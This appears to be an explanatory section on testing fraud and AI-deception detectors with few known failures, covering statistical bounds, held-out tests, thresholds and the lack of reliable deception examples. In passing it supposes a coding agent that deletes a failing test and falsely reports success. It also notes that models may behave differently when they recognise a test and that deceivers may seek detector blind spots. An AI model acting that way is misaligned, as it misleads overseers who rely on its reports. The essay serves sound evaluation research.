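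Suppose a bank blocks every card payment above €500. In its old data, 40% of frauds were above that limit, while 1% of frauds and 1% of ordinary payments were between €450 and €500, so an amount in that band was no evidence of fraud. But a thief who planned to take €800 can now avoid the block by taking €499. If every thief who would have exceeded the limit moves into the band, it will contain 41% of frauds and still only 1% of ordinary payments. An amount in the band will then be 41 times as likely for a fraud as for an ordinary payment. The bank can raise the fraud scores of such payments before it has seen any thief make this change.

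It still shouldn't block every payment in that band. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent overall, only about one in 25 in that band would be, so the amount is useful mainly in combination with other features. The limit also helps even if thieves adapt perfectly, since a thief who wanted €800 now gets €499.

Dalvi and colleagues tested their approach on spam filtering, where it did much better than an ordinary filter when the spammer adapted. But they assumed that each side knows the other's costs, and that the spammer responds to the original filter without expecting the designer to anticipate that response. The formula also works by altering known frauds, so it can predict that thieves will stay below a limit, but not that someone will invent a scam unlike any in the data.

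There is little field evidence that fraudsters respond to a particular detector. The illicit Bitcoin transactions changed after a market closed, not after anyone installed a new detector. Phishing links changed between datasets, but Fernando and Komninos had no record of which filters the attackers faced. Cordeiro and colleagues suggest that fraudsters make many small, identical charges to avoid detection. This is plausible, but a thief might also make small payments to check that a stolen card works.

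Selective labels make it hard to prove, even with a bank's own records, that thieves have responded to a new detector. Suppose thieves attempt 500 frauds of type A and 500 of type B every month, and the detector blocks 90% of type A and 10% of type B. Customers will report at most 50 successful frauds of type A and 450 of type B, where before they might have reported equal numbers. The thieves would appear to have switched to type B even though their behavior hadn't changed. To show a real response, the bank would have to count blocked attempts as well as successful ones, and compare customers protected by the new detector with similar customers who still had the old one.

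## How can a detector be tested against deceptions nobody has seen?

Nobody can directly measure how well a detector catches unseen deceptions, so developers have to use substitutes, such as leaving one known type of failure out of training and then testing the detector on it. With only a dozen failures, these tests can show that a detector is bad but not that it is good.

### How little a perfect score proves

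Suppose a detector catches all ten failures in a test. If its true miss rate is m and the failures are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − m)^10. A detector that misses a quarter of all failures would still get a perfect score about one time in 18. After n failures without a miss, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the miss rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n when n is large.

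| Failures caught, with no misses | The true miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single miss among ten failures raises the bound from 26% to 39%.

Even a large test can fail to show which detector is better when misses are very rare. The injury detectors that Ziegler and colleagues built each missed two or three of 2,447 injuries. The 95% interval for the miss rate is about 0.01% to 0.30% with two misses and 0.03% to 0.36% with three, so the test could not rank the detectors. Reliably telling two such rates apart would take about 96,000 injuries per detector, if each detector had its own sample. Only 2.4% of the snippets contained an injury, so contractors would have to label about four million snippets per detector.

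Ye and colleagues worked out how many test cases are enough to compare two detectors. Their Theorem 3 concerns the relative scoring bias, the difference in recall at the same false positive rate. Let α be the share of test cases that are failures. For the measured difference to be within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ (8 ÷ ε²) × [log(2 ÷ (1 − √(1 − δ))) × ((2 − α) ÷ α)² + a smoothness term]

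When failures are rare, the first term in the brackets usually dominates, so n grows as 1/(α²ε²). It then takes four times as many cases to halve the error, or to keep the same error when failures become half as common.

The theorem gives a sample size that is always sufficient but can be far larger than necessary. If a tenth of the cases are failures, the formula requires about 1.3 million cases to measure the difference to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. The usual normal approximation requires about 400 labelled failures, or 4,000 cases in all, once the thresholds are fixed. In Ye and colleagues' simulation, raising the share of failures from 1% to 20% roughly halved the spread of the estimates, whereas the formula implies that the error should fall twentyfold.

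The theorem's assumptions matter more than its constants. The first is that scores vary smoothly, so a small change in the threshold can't move a large group of cases across it. A language model that grades suspicion from 0 to 10 violates this assumption. The second is that the test failures are a fair sample of the failures the detector will encounter. A new type of fraud violates this second assumption, and adding more of the old types to the test doesn't help.

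### Substitutes for unseen failures

The most direct substitute for an unseen deception is a known type of failure. Engineers leave one type out of training, test the detector on it, and repeat this for each type, reporting recall separately for each.

This test is too easy if the held-out type closely resembles one in the training data. In the tests by Hopkins and colleagues, surface similarity predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories did. Held-out types can also resemble each other. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains probes on lies that a prompt requested and tests them on three other settings from Liars' Bench. Two of the three use the same kind of pressure, in which an honest answer might help someone do harm. For two of the language models, these are the only held-out settings with data. A useful check is to run a simple word-count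 classifier through the same test. If it does as well as the detector, the types probably share vocabulary.

The number of held-out deception types is also a sample size. By the formula above, a detector that does well on all three held-out types could still fail on up to 63% of new types. This bound assumes that new types arrive at random, but a deceiver would look for a type that the detector misses.

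Splitting the data by time is closer to how a developer will use the detector. Engineers train on everything known at a certain date and test on what came later. They have to use the labels as they stood on that date. If a model lied in March and staff found out in June, that transcript must be labelled as ordinary in the training data for a detector trained in April.

A time split tests a detector only against changes that occurred during the period the data covers. For example, the same publishers stayed active throughout Verma's false-news data, while a dark market closed during the Bitcoin data. An AI developer may also have replaced its model between the earlier and later periods, which makes it hard to tell whether the lies changed or only the model producing them. And if the later failures were found by the same checks as the earlier ones, both sets leave out the lies that those checks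 miss.

Engineers can test a detector on failures collected differently from those in its training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained lie detectors on one dataset and used them on another to decide which of a model's answers needed careful review. Because they fixed recall in advance, the mismatch between datasets raised the false alarm rate, which could reach impractical levels. A new source usually changes the ordinary cases as well as the failures. To find out which change makes the detector worse, engineers can test new failures against familiar ordinary cases, then familiar failures against new ordinary cases. Good results are weak evidence if the detector can use the same shortcut on both sources.

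When misses are too rare to count, developers can measure how long attackers take to find one. Ziegler and colleagues divided the total time spent by the number of successful attacks. For contractors without the rewriting tool, adversarial training increased the average time per successful attack 2.2-fold (95% interval 1.5 to 3.5). Testing on 2,447 ordinary examples of injury could not detect this difference.

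But the result depends on who attacks. With the same tool, members of the research team produced much clearer injuries than the contractors did, partly because they searched differently. Even if attackers find nothing in 100 hours, the true average could be as low as 33 hours per success, assuming that successes arrive at a steady rate. And the time needed to find one miss doesn't measure what share of real failures the detector misses.

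### Choosing the metric and the threshold

Two detectors with the same AUC can catch very different shares of failures at a low false positive rate. Suppose detector A scores 80% of failures above every ordinary case and gives the other 20% the same spread of scores as ordinary cases. Its AUC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. Detector B also has an AUC of 0.90, but its scores for failures and ordinary cases follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, A catches 80% of failures and B catches 10%.

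A balanced test has too few ordinary cases to measure a low false positive rate. If a detector raises no false alarms in a test of 100 failures and 100 ordinary cases, its false positive rate could still be 3%. At a base rate of one failure in 1,000 cases, about 97% of its alarms would then be false. Ordinary cases are plentiful, so a test can include far more of them than failures. With 100,000 ordinary cases, a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 100 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within about a fifth.

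The threshold has to be set on different data from the final test, and the two datasets should differ in the way past cases differ from future ones. Suppose a threshold gives 1% false positives on last month's transcripts, and a new product then raises the scores of ordinary transcripts by one standard deviation. The false positive rate rises to 9%. If the developer both sets the threshold and tests the detector on the new transcripts, the results won't show this increase, but it will still happen in the first weeks of use. Google's researchers chose thresholds for their Gemini probes on data without hard negatives, then tested the probes on hard negatives.

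Cooney and colleagues set the threshold for their instruction-pair probe using answers to everyday requests, which helps explain why the probe's accuracy on trained lies fell much further than its AUC. A developer who plans to reset the threshold regularly on recent ordinary cases should report recall before and after each reset.

Small details in how the threshold is set can change a detector's measured recall. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the original version of this probe caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the detector judges each response by its average token score. After they corrected this, recall on the role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

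### Are there trustworthy examples to test on?

In November 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to test a detector of strategic deception, which they define as systematic attempts to make someone believe something false in order to achieve some outcome. They borrow a distinction from research on animals. A poker player deceives strategically, bluffing because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe, while a stick insect deceives through its body and an opossum plays dead by instinct. To tell strategic deception from a reflex, researchers have to find out what the deceiver would do if its beliefs, or its target's, were different.

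Their experiments suggest that common test cases don't settle this for language models. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who had probably written the prompts in the MASK benchmark, and it often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications. Telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing almost always made it drop a MASK character. But this usually failed when a prompt had told Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen, as if the prompt had changed what it believed about itself. A detector that doesn't flag the Qwen case may be right, since Gemini may be sincerely mistaken rather than lying.

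The labels can also miss lies. In one MASK example, a church's assistant admitted that staff knew about rodents but invented reassuring details about where the rodents were. MASK labelled the answer honest because it was truthful about the one fact being checked.

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems and find none sufficient alone.

**One approach is to detect known falsehoods instead of intent.** Strategic deception requires the ability to state known falsehoods, which are much easier to elicit than strategic deception itself. Smith and colleagues object that a false statement can also be a reflex or part of a role, so researchers still have to establish what the model believes. The best reply is that many uses of detectors don't require knowing this. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that detectors help auditors find bad behaviour, from a strong hope,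 that they justify confident claims about a model's beliefs. The weak hope may only require showing that the model did something harmful and that the detector helped to catch it. Many detectors already target lies more broadly than strategic deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which tests eight published probes on models playing characters who contradict the facts, notes that some so-called deception probes are effectively trained as lie detectors.

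Developers can use a model's chain of thought to label its lies. If the model writes that it intends to deceive, the label is fairly reliable. But a test built this way contains only deception that the model put into words, and future models may not put their reasoning into words. Developers can reduce this problem by using the reasoning for labels and hiding it from the detector, as Cooney and colleagues did for their probes. Some of the problem remains, because activations during the answer may still carry traces of the written reasoning.

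**Researchers can train a model to hold a belief and lie about it.** Smith and colleagues object that training may teach the model only the false answer, and Cooney and colleagues' survey of seven families of such models supports this doubt. A confession isn't good evidence of the belief either, since an ordinary Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of questions about habits that nobody had trained into it. A stronger test is whether the belief affects other tasks. Cooney and colleagues asked models with a hidden belief about the user's gender to translate sentences whose grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The models based on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the belief for 78% of questions of this sort. But researchers can confirm a hidden belief only if some method already reveals it, so the test leaves out the lies that are hardest to detect.

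Researchers can also study deception in real use. Natural cases have more possible explanations than staged ones, and current models may not deceive strategically in such settings. But real work leaves evidence that a conversation doesn't. If a coding agent deletes a failing test and then reports that all tests passed, the logs show that the report was false and that the agent had acted to make it look true. Developers can then rerun the task with the incentive removed or with a human visibly checking the work, a design that *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) recommends. The paper also warns that ordinary benchmarks may not elicit strategic deception if models can tell a test from real use.

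Smith and colleagues leave open whether detectors trained on simple lies also catch complex ones, but they argue that nobody can check this without examples of complex lies. Their appendix contains the best answer to this problem, a game in which lying helps a player win. Two equally good players should each win half of their games. If one player gets the lie detector and then wins 60%, the detector is useful, and nobody has to label any lies. About 200 games would usually be enough to detect an advantage of that size. However, the detector might only have learned something specific to the game, such as how to recognise a player's role, so researchers would have to repeat the test with other games. Current models may also need to write out their reasoning to lie well, and a player who could read that reasoning would hardly need a detector.

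These replies make it reasonable to test detectors of false statements and harmful behaviour now. But they include no confirmed example of a capable model deceiving people for its own ends, so Smith and colleagues' central objection stands.

### A test plan for twelve failures

Suppose a developer has 12 confirmed failures, four each of invented data, hidden mistakes and false claims to have finished a task. It also has a million ordinary transcripts. It could proceed as follows:

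1. Count incidents, not transcripts, so that 27 summaries altered in the same way are one failure. Write down the types, the training settings and a false positive cap of 0.1% before looking at any scores.
2. Divide the ordinary transcripts by date. Use the oldest for training, newer ones to set the threshold and the newest 100,000 for the final test. Include a product in the final test that is absent from the rest.
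3. Train on two types and test on the third, in all three combinations. Run a normal-only detector, a prompted language model and a word-count classifier on the same cases.
4. Train on the eight earliest failures and test on the last four.
5. Ask people who haven't seen the training data to spend a fixed number of hours producing lies that the detector misses. Report these results separately from those on real failures.
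6. Read the 100 highest-scoring transcripts in the final test, and a random sample of the rest, to look for lies that nobody had noticed.
7. Train the final detector on all 12 failures. Whenever staff confirm a new failure, record the score the detector gave it before adding it to the training set.

This plan would measure the false positive rate well, including on the new product. It could also reveal a serious weakness, since a detector that misses all four failures of a held-out type probably has a recall of no more than 53% on that type. Comparing two detectors is harder. With 12 held-out failures, one detector would have to catch at least six that the other misses for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, even if the other catches none that the first misses.

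Success would prove much less. After catching all four failures of a held-out type, a detector could still have a miss rate as high as 53%, and catching all 12 would only lower that limit to 22%. Even these limits assume that future failures resemble the ones that surfaced. The tests would also use three detectors trained on eight failures each, whereas the final detector would be trained on all 12 and couldn't be tested on real failures until new ones surfaced.

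This plan wouldn't measure the detector's recall on a fourth type of lie, on lies that every existing check misses, or on a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. The developer could use the detector to choose which transcripts people read first, but couldn't treat a lack of alarms as evidence that the model is honest.
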